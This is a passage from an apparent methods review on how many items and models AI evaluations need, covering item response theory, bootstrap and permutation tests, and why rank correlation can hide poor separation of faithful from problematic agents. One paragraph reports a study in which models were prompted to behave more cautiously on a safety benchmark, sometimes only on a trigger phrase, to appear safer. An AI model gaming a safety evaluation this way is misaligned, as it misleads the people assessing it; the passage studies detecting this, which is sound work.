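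They tested six ways of choosing questions, using published results for 366 models on the knowledge benchmark MMLU and 470 models on three other benchmarks. With ten questions, even the best method could not consistently rank models less than 3.5 points apart on MMLU-Pro, 3 points apart on MMLU, or 6 points apart on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. Other methods did much worse. With ten random questions from MMLU, the smallest difference that could be detected was 20 points.

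Tau can differ between benchmarks even when the minimum detectable difference is about the same. Choosing ten questions with the best method gave a tau of 0.73 on BIG-Bench Hard but only 0.43 on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, although the minimum detectable difference was about 6 points on both. The models' accuracies ranged from 25% to 75% on BIG-Bench Hard and from 21% to 45% on GPQA, so far fewer pairs on GPQA were at least 6 points apart.

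The noise model above predicts how fast the detectable difference should shrink. Two models whose true averages differ by *D* keep their order with probability Φ(*D*/(*s*√(2/*J*))), which reaches 80% when

*D* = 0.84 × *s* × √(2/*J*).

Halving the detectable difference therefore takes four times as many items, and ten times as many items reduce it by a factor of 3.2. One of the methods, tinyBenchmarks, did slightly better on BIG-Bench Hard, where the detectable difference was 16 points with 10 questions, 4 points with 100 and 1 point with 1,000.

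Yauney and colleagues found that ranking models with fairly similar scores often takes about 250 questions. With that many questions, the smallest detectable difference in scores was 2 points or less for every question-selection method, and random selection did about as well as the others.

Similar models are common in practice. Among 32 instruction-tuned models with 8 billion parameters, most scored between 27% and 40% on MMLU-Pro, and 51% of the pairs differed by at most 5 points. With 25 questions, every method had a detectable difference of at least 5 points, so Yauney and colleagues conclude that such a short test is unlikely to preserve those comparisons. The result shows only that the test ranks these pairs correctly less than 80% of the time, which can still be better than chance. Even with 1,000 questions, most methods had a detectable difference of 2 points, and 21% of the pairs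 differed by no more than that.

### Signal and noise

The formulas treat all items as equally useful, but some items add more noise than information. Heineman and colleagues measure a benchmark's signal as the difference between the highest and lowest scores in a group of models, divided by the mean score. They measure noise as the standard deviation of one model's scores over the last few checkpoints (saved versions) of its training, also divided by the mean. The ratio of signal to noise predicted whether small models would rank training data in the same order as larger ones, with a correlation of 0.79 across benchmarks. Neither signal nor noise alone was a good predictor.

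They then ranked MMLU's subtasks by this ratio and kept the highest. Sixteen subtasks gave a higher ratio than the full benchmark, and the small models' rankings agreed with the large models' 2.6 percentage points more often. Some of the discarded subtasks were probably faulty. Of 20 subtasks in which at least 5% of the questions contain errors, ten were among the 20 with the lowest ratios.

Changing the scoring rule helped even more in some cases. Small models rarely get the final answer right on one set of mathematics problems, so their share of correct answers gives little information about them. When Heineman and colleagues measured how much probability the models gave to the correct answer text, the share of pairs ranked alike rose from 51% to 90%.

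This noise comes from training, so scoring more items doesn't necessarily reduce it. The signal, like *R*, is calculated without labels, so choosing subtasks with a high signal-to-noise ratio could favour those that separate large models from small ones over those that separate faithful models from problematic ones.

### Item response theory as a way to use fewer items

Item response theory offers a more detailed way to choose items. Its most common version for pass-or-fail items gives each item a difficulty *b* and a discrimination *a*, and models the probability that a model with ability *θ* passes as

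*P* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*θ* − *b*))).

A model's probability of passing an item, *P*, rises more sharply with ability when the item's discrimination, *a*, is higher. The item's information about the model is *a*²*P*(1 − *P*), which is greatest when discrimination is high and the model has an even chance of passing. An adaptive test gives a model the most informative item, updates the estimate of its ability after the response, and then picks the next item.

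Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, tried this on six safety benchmarks. They estimated the item parameters from some of the models and then ranked ten others, repeating the procedure with 70 to 100 random splits. The table shows the rho with the full benchmark's ranking at the point where the adaptive test first reached about 0.90, except for SafetyBench, where it never did:

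| Benchmark | Items used | Items in full | Rho, adaptive | Rho, random items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIR-Bench 2024 | 6 | 5,694 | 0.91 | 0.73 |
| HarmBench | 17 | 400 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| SimpleSafetyTest | 20 | 100 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Anthropic Red Team | 51 | 1,000 | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| WMDP (biology) | 78 | 1,273 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| SafetyBench | over 3,000 | 11,435 | 0.82 | 0.97 |

The adaptive test cut the number of items by at least 80% wherever it reached the threshold, but random selection cut it as much on HarmBench and worked better on SafetyBench. The adaptive test's advantage can also disappear quickly. With 38 items from AIR-Bench, it had a rho of 0.94 and random selection 0.93. Spagliardi and colleagues suggest that the benchmark has few highly informative items, so the adaptive test soon runs out of them.

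*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* used 192 models and found a similar pattern. About ten adaptively chosen items reproduced the model rankings on HarmBench and two other benchmarks with a rho of 0.92 to 0.94, and estimated the full scores with 18–34% less error than ten random items. With 50 items, random selection estimated the scores at least as well as adaptive selection on five of the eight benchmarks. The two studies seem to disagree about HarmBench, but one compares errors in the scores and the other compares rankings, and they used different numbers of models to estimate the item parameters.

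Estimating those parameters is probably the main weakness of the approach. Human exams may have thousands of test-takers, while AI benchmarks often have more items than models. When *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* fitted its model separately to two halves of the pool, the 25 HarmBench items that appeared most discriminating in one half kept only 38% of their discrimination in the other. Adding prior assumptions that rule out extreme values raised this to 76%. For SafetyBench, Spagliardi and colleagues had 29 models and used 19 of them to estimate the parameters of more than 11,000 items, which may help explain why the method did badly there.

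*Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* (Jiang, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) tested four estimation methods in 18,000 simulated conditions. The classical methods could become too slow for large benchmarks. The faster methods could give unreliable rankings and item parameters when there were few models or their abilities were not normally distributed. A validation pool tends to have both problems, because it is small and, if the score works, its models form two clusters.

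Researchers can also select items without item response theory. *SparseEval* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) trains a small neural network to predict a model's full score from a few items, repeatedly replacing the least useful item with one that tracks the network's remaining errors. With 100 items from MMLU, the resulting ranking had a tau of 0.908 with the full ranking, compared with 0.829 for a method based on item response theory. This means about 5% of model pairs were in the wrong order, instead of 9%.

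### Selecting items without labels

All of these methods aim to reproduce a benchmark's existing scores or ranking, rather than to preserve its ability to separate faithful from problematic models. Suppose that 90 of 100 items test general skill and ten test whether a model invents facts. If only two of the 100 models used to choose the items invent facts, nearly all the models will pass those ten items. A method that looks for items on which many models differ will tend to drop those ten. The shortened test will still rank the models almost as before, but it may have lost the only items that could identify a problematic model. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* removed the items that all its models passed or all failed. This makes sense for comparing those models, but a new, less safe model might have failed some of the items they all passed.

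Selection by item response theory also works best when all items measure one ability. In *How Many Items Do You Really Need?*, a student project by Katupputhur Ramprasath, the most informative 5% of items in a version of MMLU gave a rho of 0.96, against 0.78 for a random 5%. On BBQ, which tests for several kinds of social bias, even 20% of the items gave only 0.63. These figures may be optimistic, because the project seems to have chosen and tested the items on the same models.

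Ability on one safety benchmark can even be negatively correlated with ability on another. In the 192-model study, ability on HarmBench, which rewards refusing harmful requests, correlated at about −0.7 with ability on a benchmark that rewards answering harmless ones. An evaluator has to decide how to weigh the two before asking how many items are needed.

The estimated ability can also rank models differently from the plain average. *Position* (2025), a paper on what evaluation scores are supposed to measure, points out that two models with the same accuracy can get different ability estimates if they fail on different items. Researchers who publish a ranking AUC should therefore state whether they computed it from ability estimates or plain averages. To check that a shortened test still separates the groups, they would need to choose the items with one set of labelled models, compute the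 ranking AUC on another set of models, and compare it with the AUC from random subsets of items of the same size.

*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* also shows that reducing each model's results to a single number can discard the evidence an evaluator needs. The researchers used system prompts to make models act more cautiously during a HarmBench test, so that they would look safer than they are. Models that did this on every item raised their estimated ability by a median of 1.69. Those that did it only in their weakest category, or only when a certain phrase appeared, raised it by just 0.24 to 0.35.

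Ordinary models differ much more than that. If their abilities have a standard deviation of about 1, the value assumed in advance when fitting the model, the ceiling formula gives Φ(0.35/√2). Ability then separates the selective cases from ordinary models with an AUC of at most about 0.60, however many items they answer. The researchers did much better with a statistic for detecting models that pass hard items while failing easy ones. With the threshold set to flag 10% of ordinary models, it flagged 90% of the runs that were cautious only in the weakest category and 97% of those that relied on a phrase.

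## How many models are needed

Scoring more items makes each model's average more precise but doesn't add any models. The ranking AUC for PubMed depends on four faithful agents, whether they summarise 200 articles or 20,000. Four other faithful prompts might have given a noticeably different AUC, and we can't estimate how different by scoring more articles.

### What a confidence interval covers

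Robertson reports a PubMed AUC of 0.967, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.942 to 0.983. The interval's width is equivalent to only about two and a half of the 60 pairs. It was calculated with a bootstrap, which repeatedly draws a new data set from the existing one with replacement, so that some entries appear several times and others not at all, and recalculates the statistic each time. The interval is the range of the middle 95% of results.

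Robertson redrew the agent–item scores 500 times and refitted the model each time, but kept the same 4 faithful and 15 problematic agents throughout. The interval therefore covers the luck of which scores went into the fit. Robertson describes the results as stable across training samples, which is accurate, but the interval says nothing about other agents. (For a separate question, whether the scores fit an additive model, Robertson did resample agents as well as items.)

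The item-level AUCs of Robertson and Koyejo have the same limitation, because their bootstrap resamples items. Their AUC for peer reviews, 0.544 ± 0.007, is clearly above 0.5 for the agents they tested, but other agents could give a different result.

*A Statistical Analysis of Summarization Evaluation Metrics using Resampling Methods* (2021) compares three ways to bootstrap a correlation between two sets of scores for the same systems. Resampling the input documents estimates how much the correlation would vary with new documents and the same systems. Resampling the systems estimates how much it would vary with new systems and the same documents, and resampling both estimates how much it would vary if both were new.

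Using more documents mainly reduces the uncertainty that comes from the choice of documents. *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics* (2022) scored systems on every available test document instead of only those with human ratings. On two data sets, this narrowed the confidence intervals by 14% and 12% when both systems and documents were resampled, but by only 1% and 6% when only systems were resampled.

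### The standard error of a ranking AUC

Hanley and McNeil's formula estimates how much an AUC would vary between pools of different models. For *f* faithful and *n* problematic models and an AUC of *A*, the standard error is

SE = √( [*A*(1 − *A*) + (*f* − 1)(*Q*₁ − *A*²) + (*n* − 1)(*Q*₂ − *A*²)] / (*fn*) ),

where *Q*₁ = *A*/(2 − *A*) and *Q*₂ = 2*A*²/(1 + *A*). *Q*₁ estimates the chance that two random faithful models both outrank the same problematic one, and *Q*₂ the chance that one faithful model outranks two problematic ones. These terms account for pairs that share a model.

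For the PubMed pool, *A* is 58/60, *A*² is 0.9344, *Q*₁ is 0.9355 and *Q*₂ is 0.9503. The variance is (0.0322 + 3 × 0.0010 + 14 × 0.0158)/60 = 0.0043, so the standard error is about 0.065. Robertson's published interval corresponds to a standard error of about 0.010, less than a sixth as large.

The formula assumes a particular shape for the two groups' scores. DeLong's method avoids this assumption by using each model's concordance fraction, which is the share of models in the other group that it is ranked correctly against. To get the standard error, the method divides the variance of the faithful models' fractions by *f* and that of the problematic models' fractions by *n*, adds the results and takes the square root. Only two orders of the PubMed agents give 58 correct pairs, and their standard errors are 0.040 and 0.038.

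With only four faithful agents, it is hard to say which estimate is better. *Confidence limits, error bars and method comparison in molecular modeling. Part 1* compared the two methods on 40 data sets from drug discovery. The methods mostly agreed well, but differed most on the two data sets with the fewest active molecules (eight and sixteen). Even the lower PubMed estimate is nearly four times what the published interval implies.

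The uncertainty is much greater for peer reviews, where the AUC is 0.646. Robertson doesn't state the group sizes or give an interval. Groups of 4 faithful and 12 problematic agents would fit the published AUC and give a standard error of about 0.17. The rough 95% interval would then be 0.31 to 0.98, so the true AUC could be no better than chance or close to perfect.

This also weakens the contrast between domains. The AUCs for PubMed and peer reviews differ by 0.32, with a standard error of about 0.18 (√(0.065² + 0.17²)). If the two true AUCs were equal, a difference this large would arise by chance roughly 8% of the time. These two AUCs are therefore only weak evidence that peer-review agents are harder to tell apart, though Robertson may be right that they are.

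### When the AUC is close to 1

When an AUC is near 1, adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors can give a confidence interval that extends above 1, the maximum. For PubMed, the interval is 0.84 to 1.09. *GraphNetz* (2026), a tool for comparing neural networks, warns of the same problem with accuracies near 100% and offers the bootstrap as an alternative because bootstrap intervals stay within the possible range.

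To make the bootstrap cover new agents, each resample draws, with replacement, four faithful agents from the original four and fifteen problematic agents from the original fifteen. The AUC depends only on the agents' order, so the interval can be calculated without their scores. The interval is 0.87 to 1.00 for either possible order of the PubMed agents.

The bootstrap fails when the observed AUC is exactly 1, because every resample will also have an AUC of 1. An exact bound still works. Suppose ten faithful models all outrank ten problematic ones. Matching each faithful model with a different problematic one gives ten independent pairs, all in the right order. If the true AUC were 0.74, this would happen only about 5% of the time (0.74¹⁰), so 0.74 is a one-sided 95% lower limit. This limit is conservative because it uses only ten of the 100 possible pairs. With thirty models in each group,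 the same method gives a limit of 0.90.

### Testing against chance

Testing whether an AUC is better than chance is easier than estimating how large it is, and an exact permutation test can do it even for small pools of models. If the labels are unrelated to the scores, every way of assigning the labels to the models is equally likely. The *p*-value is the share of assignments that give an AUC at least as high as the one observed.

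There are 3,876 ways to choose which 4 of 19 agents are faithful. One of them puts all 60 pairs in the right order, one puts 59 and two put 58, so the *p*-value for PubMed is 4/3,876, or 0.001. Chance is a very poor explanation for this result, though the true AUC could plausibly be anywhere from the high 0.80s upwards. For the 4 faithful and 12 problematic peer-review agents, 406 of 1,820 assignments would put at least 31 of the 48 pairs in the right order, so *p* is 0.22.

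Very small pools can't provide strong evidence even if the score works perfectly:

| Faithful models | Problematic models | Possible assignments | Lowest one-sided *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 20 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 19 | 20 | 0.05 |
| 4 | 4 | 70 | 0.014 |
| 5 | 5 | 252 | 0.004 |
| 4 | 15 | 3,876 | 0.0003 |

With three faithful and three problematic models, perfect separation gives a one-sided p-value of 0.05, which only just reaches the usual threshold, and a two-sided p-value of 0.10. One faithful model and nineteen problematic ones give the same p-values. Testing more scores makes a chance result more likely. If a researcher tests seven unrelated, meaningless scores on three models per group, there is a 30% chance that at least one separates the groups perfectly in the expected direction.

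### Planning the size of a pool

Researchers can use the standard error to choose a pool size before collecting data, or to check whether an existing pool is large enough. A medical study, *The utility of angiopoietin-2 and blood cell-derived biomarker indices*, checked whether 193 patients recruited for other research were enough to assess a blood test meant to identify patients whose lung failure improves quickly. The researchers expected about 41 patients to improve quickly and 152 not to, and they expected an AUC of 0.75. The formula gave a standard error of 0.047 and an interval of about 0.66 to 0.84. The researchers considered that narrow enough, but few validation pools of AI models have 193 members.

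For an expected AUC of 0.9, Hanley and McNeil's formula gives these values:

| Faithful models | Problematic models | Standard error | Approximate lower 95% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 0.108 | 0.69 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.074 | 0.75 |
| 20 | 20 | 0.051 | 0.80 |
| 30 | 30 | 0.042 | 0.82 |
| 50 | 50 | 0.032 | 0.84 |
| 100 | 100 | 0.023 | 0.86 |
| 4 | 15 | 0.109 | 0.69 |
| 4 | 100 | 0.104 | 0.70 |

Ten models per group are enough to show that a score with an AUC of 0.9 is better than chance, but distinguishing 0.9 from 0.8 takes about 30 per group. The last two rows show the effect of an unbalanced pool. A pool with 4 faithful and 15 problematic models is no more informative than one with 5 of each. Adding 85 more problematic models hardly helps, because the result still depends on which 4 faithful models the researcher chose. An evaluator who can add only a few more models should usually add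 them to the smaller group.

### Intervals for rho and tau

Intervals around rank correlations also differ in whether they reflect uncertainty from the choice of models or the choice of questions. *HAKARI-Bench* (Tateno, 2026) shortens large benchmarks for document-search models and checks whether the short versions rank the models as the originals do. For 18 models, rho between one original and its short version was 0.983, and resampling the models gave an interval of 0.912 to 0.998. Namjoo and colleagues instead kept their 14 models fixed and resampled the questions in their cleaned version of TruthfulQA. Their rho was 0.915, with an interval of 0.81 to 0.99.

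Tateno's interval is relevant to someone who wants to use the short benchmark on new models. Namjoo and colleagues' interval shows how much the rho for the same 14 models might change with a different sample of questions. It is wider, but that doesn't mean it covers more sources of uncertainty.

A third option is to resample repeated runs. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) ranked eight neural-network designs after tuning their settings in two ways, and the two rankings were identical. Resampling the training runs of each design gave intervals of 0.929 to 1 for rho and 0.857 to 1 for tau. At the lower limit for tau, two of the 28 pairs of designs are in opposite order in the two rankings. Resampling the designs themselves would have given 1 every time, because any selection of designs has the same order in both rankings.

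Bootstrap intervals for a high correlation can be lopsided. In *RehearsalBench*, the rho between the benchmark and real company changes is 0.92, with an interval of 0.50 to 0.92. The bootstrap redraws the real changes but keeps the benchmark ranking fixed, which adds noise to one of the two rankings and tends to lower a correlation that is already high. A permutation test that shuffled the 12 models' real-change scores gave *p* = 0.0002, so the agreement is unlikely to be chance. But a separate test of whether the models' scores on the real changes differ at all gave weaker evidence (*p* = 0.07).

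There is also a formula for rho that needs no resampling. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) uses it to compare rankings of ten models. It converts rho to *z* = ½ ln((1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ)), which has a standard error of about

√((1 + ρ²/2)/(*k* − 3))

for *k* models. One adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors and converts the limits back to correlations. For a rho of 0.90, this gives:

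| Models | Approximate 95% interval for rho |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.53 to 0.98 |
| 30 | 0.77 to 0.96 |
| 100 | 0.84 to 0.94 |

Robertson's rho of 0.972 for 30 agents gets an interval of 0.93 to 0.99, only slightly wider than the published 0.942 to 0.986. Ignoring the choice of agents therefore matters much less for rho than for the AUC, partly because rho uses all 30 agents and doesn't depend on a group of four. The sparse and dense data share some scores, which pushes the estimate upwards, and neither interval corrects for this.

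The formula is unreliable for very small pools. *Is Capability a Liability?* (2026), a study of whether more capable language models make worse forecasts, resamples its 26 to 29 models to get intervals for rho, but uses exact permutation tests for subsets of ten or fewer related models. *N* models can be ordered in *N*! ways, so the lowest possible two-sided *p*-value with such a test, for either rho or tau, is 2/*N*!, which is 0.083 for four models and 0.017 for five.

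A quicker check is to recalculate the correlation with one model left out at a time. *FLARE* (2026), which ranks text-embedding models without labelled data, did this with eight models. On one data set, rho between its ranking and the ranking from labelled data stayed between 0.857 and 0.964, but on another it ranged from 0.143 to 0.607. The paper calls these ranges confidence intervals, but they understate the uncertainty because each calculation keeps seven of the same eight models. They are more useful for finding a model that has a large effect on the result.

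### When models are not independent

All these formulas and tests treat each model as a separate draw from some larger population, which repeated runs of one model are not. Gautam and colleagues computed each AUC from ten runs of a safe model and ten of its altered copy, so their bootstrap intervals apply only to further runs of those two models. Counting each model size as one comparison leaves three pairs, all in the right order, which would happen by chance one time in eight.

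The same problem arises in medicine when one patient contributes several data points. The review *Artificial Intelligence for Breast MRI Lesion Classification* warns that Hanley and McNeil's formula may understate the uncertainty when some patients have more than one lesion in the data.

Different prompts produce more variation than repeated runs do, but Robertson's agents all share one underlying model, GPT-4o-mini. The standard error of 0.065 is best understood as covering other prompts of the same kinds given to that model. It can't cover other underlying models, because results from one model don't show how much models vary. Under TVD-MI, each agent's score also depends on the other agents, so a bootstrap that drew the same agent twice and recomputed the scores would compare that agent with itself. The interval of 0.87 to 1.00 avoids this by keeping the original scores, so it assumes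 a fixed set of comparison agents.

Members of a model family often share training data and methods, so they may make similar mistakes. The 14 models in the study by Namjoo and colleagues come from about nine families and include three versions of Qwen2.5, two of Pythia and two of OPT. A rough correction is to divide the number of models by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*, where *m* is the number of models per family and *r* is the correlation between family members' scores. Thirty models in six families of five, with a correlation of 0.5, would be equivalent to about 30/(1 + 4 × 0.5) = 10 independent models.

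The effect of model families on ranking AUC depends on how the labels are distributed among them. If every family has both faithful and problematic members, comparing models within a family cancels out whatever they share. If all the faithful models come from one developer, the AUC may measure the difference between developers, however many models there are. Researchers can account for families by resampling whole families in the bootstrap and shuffling labels only within families in the permutation test. With three matched pairs, there are only 2³ = 8 ways to shuffle the labels, hence the one-in-eight figure for SimpleAudit.

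### Comparing scoring methods on one small pool

Researchers often want to know which of several scoring methods separates the groups best, and this can take far more models than testing one method. Robertson's comparison on PubMed has seven methods for estimating the full table of scores from a third of it:

| Method | Typical error on held-out scores | Rho | Tau | Ranking AUC | Correct pairs out of 60 |
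|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ability minus difficulty, with limits (recommended) | 0.121 | 0.971 | 0.894 | 0.967 | 58 |
| The same, with an adjusted scale | 0.122 | 0.971 | 0.894 | 0.967 | 58 |
| Rasch model, probit | 0.122 | 0.965 | 0.876 | 0.983 | 59 |
| Rasch model, logit | 0.123 | 0.964 | 0.871 | 0.983 | 59 |
| Nuclear norm | 0.126 | 0.974 | 0.894 | 0.950 | 57 |
| Singular value decomposition | 0.172 | 0.923 | 0.807 | 0.967 | 58 |
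| UV factorisation | 0.196 | 0.983 | 0.913 | 0.967 | 58 |

The best method depends on the measure. The recommended method predicts held-out scores best, and the two Rasch models (standard item response models) have the highest AUC. UV factorisation, which multiplies agent factors by item factors, has the highest rho and tau even though it has the largest error. This is possible because errors do not change the ranking if they affect all agents equally or average out over an agent's items.

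The AUCs differ by only one pair, so this pool can't show which method separates the groups best. Rho and tau are only slightly more informative. Every method except singular value decomposition has values inside the published intervals for the recommended method. The prediction errors use up to 1,200 held-out scores and distinguish the two worst methods from the rest much more clearly, but they don't measure how well a method separates the groups.

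Two methods tested on the same models tend to make the same mistakes, which makes the difference between their AUCs more precise than either AUC alone. Analysts can take advantage of this by resampling the models once and recomputing both AUCs on each resample. Even so, small differences require very large samples. Emir, Can and colleagues (2026), in *Sample size and power analysis for ROC AUC differences in diagnostic tests*, calculated how many cases are needed for an 80% chance of detecting an improvement over an AUC of 0.80:

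| Better AUC | Cases needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 0.82 | 909 to 3,709 |
| 0.84 | 225 to 919 |
| 0.86 | 100 to 404 |
| 0.88 | 56 to 225 |
| 0.90 | 36 to 142 |

The lower numbers apply when the two tests produce continuous scores with a correlation of 0.8, and the higher numbers when they produce ratings on a short scale with a correlation of 0.3. Scores for AI models are usually closer to the first case. The numbers would differ somewhat for AUCs near 0.97, but a pool with four faithful agents is far too small to detect a difference of 0.017.

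## Why a high rank correlation does not show separation

In Robertson's comparison of three domains, rank correlation is high throughout but ranking AUC is not:

| Domain | Typical prediction error, dense | Typical prediction error, sparse | Rho, sparse against dense | Ranking AUC, sparse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubMed (medical summaries) | 0.111 | 0.117 | 0.972 | 0.967 |
| OPUS (translations) | 0.123 | 0.126 | 0.983 | 0.938 |
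| ICLR (peer reviews) | 0.129 | 0.135 | 0.950 | 0.646 |

In peer review (ICLR), the faithful agent outranks the problematic one in only about 65% of pairs, but a reader who saw only the rho column would think the evaluation worked about equally well in all three domains. Rho implies that a typical agent moved 2.0 places between the dense and sparse rankings in PubMed, 1.6 in OPUS and 2.6 in ICLR.

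Robertson attributes this to "inherent differences in agent discriminability rather than failures of sparse recovery". On this view, the peer-review agents are hard to tell apart, and scoring the whole table would not help. There is good evidence that sparse scoring is not the cause, but weaker evidence that the difficulty comes from the agents rather than the score.

### Whether sparse scoring caused the low AUC

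The rho of 0.950 isn't enough by itself to settle this. For example, a pool of 29 agents could include 4 faithful and 12 problematic ones, group sizes that fit the published AUC. If the dense ranking had the four faithful agents at the top, followed by five problematic ones, its AUC would be 1. The sparse ranking could begin with four of those problematic agents, followed by three faithful agents, the fifth problematic agent and the last faithful one, with the other agents' ranks unchanged. Then 17 of the 48 faithful–problematic pairs would be in the wrong order, giving an AUC of 31/48, or 0.646. The squared differences in rank would add up to 138, so rho between the two rankings would be 0.966. Sparse scoring could therefore have caused the whole loss of separation and still left rho above the published value.

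That would be an unlikely coincidence, though, because Robertson removed scores at random and all four faithful agents would have had to fall relative to the others. Removing all the noise would raise the AUC only to about 0.66, according to a rough estimate based on the reliability of the averages.

Peer review was also difficult before Robertson removed any scores. In the earlier study, Robertson and Koyejo found an item-level AUC of 0.544 for TVD-MI on peer reviews, the lowest of their ten domains. The next lowest was 0.703. The three other methods they compared did worse still on peer reviews, with AUCs of 0.484, 0.483 and 0.417. (The small number of agents is a separate problem, since it gives the ranking AUC a standard error of about 0.17.)

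Robertson could check the claim directly by publishing the dense AUC for peer review. The dense scores already exist, so this would take no new calls to the critic.

### Averages that repeat but do not separate

Robertson and Koyejo published average scores for five of the peer-review agents, and these suggest how a ranking can be stable without separating the groups:

| Agent | Label | TVD-MI | Win rate with a judge that saw the paper |
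|---|---|---|---|
| Standard faithful agent | faithful | 0.901 | 0.698 |
| Low-effort agent | problematic | 0.894 | 0.539 |
| Agent that altered results | problematic | 0.893 | 0.565 |
| Human reviews | faithful | 0.818 | 0.436 |
| Agent that misrepresented methods | problematic | 0.758 | 0.615 |

Most of the variation in the averages is between agents with the same label. The two faithful averages differ by 0.083, and the three problematic ones span 0.136, but the mean of the faithful averages is only 0.011 above the mean of the problematic ones.

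If a second round of scoring produced the same five averages, rho and tau would both be 1, but the faithful agent would still score higher in only four of the six pairs, for an AUC of 0.67. Scoring more items would give stronger evidence that the human reviews score below the low-effort agent, when according to the labels they should score above it.

These are only five agents, chosen as illustrations, so 0.67 may be close to the published 0.646 by coincidence. Robertson also reports a mean score of 0.18 for the later data, far below these averages, so the two studies may have converted the critic's answers into scores differently.

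Careless and careful reviews may score alike because the critic judges whether two reviews concern the same paper. A review that changes the reported results, or one based on brief notes, will still mention the paper's topic, method and data sets. Robertson and Koyejo acknowledge that the score measures "information shared with peers, not correctness". They attribute the difficulty of peer review to compression, since a review is about a twentieth as long as the paper and leaves out most of its content. But the low-effort reviews averaged 0.894 on a scale that ends at 1, which suggests that the critic also had little trouble matching careless reviews.

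So the agents may not be inherently hard to separate. The language-model judge that could read the paper gave the standard faithful agent a win rate of 0.698 and the low-effort agent 0.539. That gap is 61% of the range of the judge's five win rates, while the TVD-MI gap between the same two agents is 5% of the range of the five TVD-MI averages. The judge was not better overall. It put the human reviews last, so its AUC on these five agents is 0.50, and its Cohen's *d* for all the peer-review agents was 0.26, compared with 1.82 for TVD-MI. Still, how well a pool separates depends on the score as well as the agents, so an evaluator with an AUC of 0.646 should consider changing the score before concluding that the agents are indistinguishable.

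### Constructed cases in which the statistics part

Rank correlation and ranking AUC constrain each other little, as two invented rankings show. Suppose a pool of 30 models contains 4 faithful models, 15 problematic ones and 11 that the AUC leaves out, as in PubMed. The first ranking puts the 4 faithful models at the top, then 6 problematic ones, then the other 20 models. The second moves those 6 problematic models above the 4 faithful ones and changes nothing else.

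Each faithful model falls six places and each of the six problematic models rises four. The squared differences add up to 4 × 36 + 6 × 16 = 240, so

ρ = 1 − 6 × 240 / (30 × 899) = 0.947.

Only 24 of the 435 pairs of models are discordant, so tau is 1 − 48/435 = 0.890. But all 24 are among the 60 pairs that match a faithful model with a problematic one, so the AUC falls from 1.00 to 36/60 = 0.60.

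Robertson reports the same tau of 0.890 for PubMed, where about 24 pairs were also discordant. The AUC there fell by only one pair, from 59/60 to 58/60. The same tau can therefore accompany an AUC loss of 0.02 or 0.40, depending on which pairs change order.

Random gaps in the data are unlikely to produce the invented case, but a change that affects one type of model could. Suppose an evaluator replaces a judge with a cheaper one that doesn't notice selective omissions. If six problematic models all rely on such omissions, they will rise in the ranking together, while the other models stay in much the same order.

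The opposite can happen as well. Take just the 4 faithful and 15 problematic models, with every faithful model on top, and reverse the order within each group. The faithful models still outrank all the problematic ones, so the AUC is still 1.00. The squared differences add up to 20 for the faithful group and 1,120 for the problematic group, and

ρ = 1 − 6 × 1,140 / (19 × 360) = 0.

Tau is even lower, at −0.30, because 111 of the 171 pairs are discordant. An evaluator who relied on rank correlation would discard the second ranking as unrelated to the first, although both separate the groups perfectly.

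Robertson's comparison of seven estimation methods on PubMed includes a mild example of each case. Singular value decomposition had the lowest rho but the same AUC as the recommended method. The nuclear-norm method had the second-highest rho but the lowest AUC, by only one pair.

### A bound on how much the AUC can change

Rank correlation does limit how much the AUC can differ between two rankings of the same models. Suppose that neither ranking has ties. Of the *fn* faithful–problematic pairs, let *L* be the number that the first ranking orders correctly and the second does not, and let *G* be the number for which the reverse is true. Every other pair contributes equally to both AUCs, so

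AUC₁ − AUC₂ = (*L* − *G*)/(*fn*).

The discordant faithful–problematic pairs number *L* + *G*. The difference between *L* and *G* can't be larger than their sum, which gives

|AUC₁ − AUC₂| ≤ (*L* + *G*)/(*fn*).

The AUC changes by at most the number of discordant faithful–problematic pairs divided by the total number of faithful–problematic pairs. It changes by less if some pairs improve while others get worse.

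Published studies rarely count these particular discordant pairs, but they may report tau, which gives the number of discordant pairs of every kind. For *k* models, that number is (1 − τ) × *k*(*k* − 1)/4. In the worst case, all of them are faithful–problematic pairs, so

|AUC₁ − AUC₂| ≤ (1 − τ) × *k*(*k* − 1)/(4*fn*).

The usefulness of this bound depends heavily on the pool:

| Models ranked | Faithful | Problematic | Largest possible change in AUC if tau is 0.89 | Tau that guarantees a change of at most 0.05 |
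|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 4 | 15 | 0.40 | 0.99 |
| 19 | 4 | 15 | 0.16 | 0.97 |
| 20 | 10 | 10 | 0.10 | 0.95 |
| 100 | 50 | 50 | 0.11 | 0.95 |

When the two groups are equal in size and every model has a label, the AUC can change by no more than about 1 − τ. In the first constructed case, it changes by the full 0.40 that this limit allows. The limit is much looser for PubMed because rho and tau are calculated from 435 pairs of models, and only 60 of those pairs count towards the AUC.

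Even a tau of 1 guarantees only that the two rankings have the same AUC, which could be 1, 0.646 or 0.

### How a wide range of models raises the correlation

A high rho is also easy to obtain when the pool includes models of very different ability. Suppose an evaluation measures only a model's approximate size. It always places models in the right size tier, but their order within each tier is random and changes with each run. Each tier has five faithful and five problematic models.

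With *g* tiers of *m* models, the random order within one tier gives squared differences that add up to *m*(*m*² − 1)/6 on average. Adding up the tiers and putting the total into the formula for rho gives

expected ρ = 1 − (*m*² − 1)/(*g*²*m*² − 1),

which is about 1 − 1/*g*². The results for tiers of ten models are:

| Tiers | Models | Expected rho | Expected tau | Expected ranking AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
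| 1 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 20 | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 30 | 0.89 | 0.69 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 50 | 0.96 | 0.82 | 0.5 |

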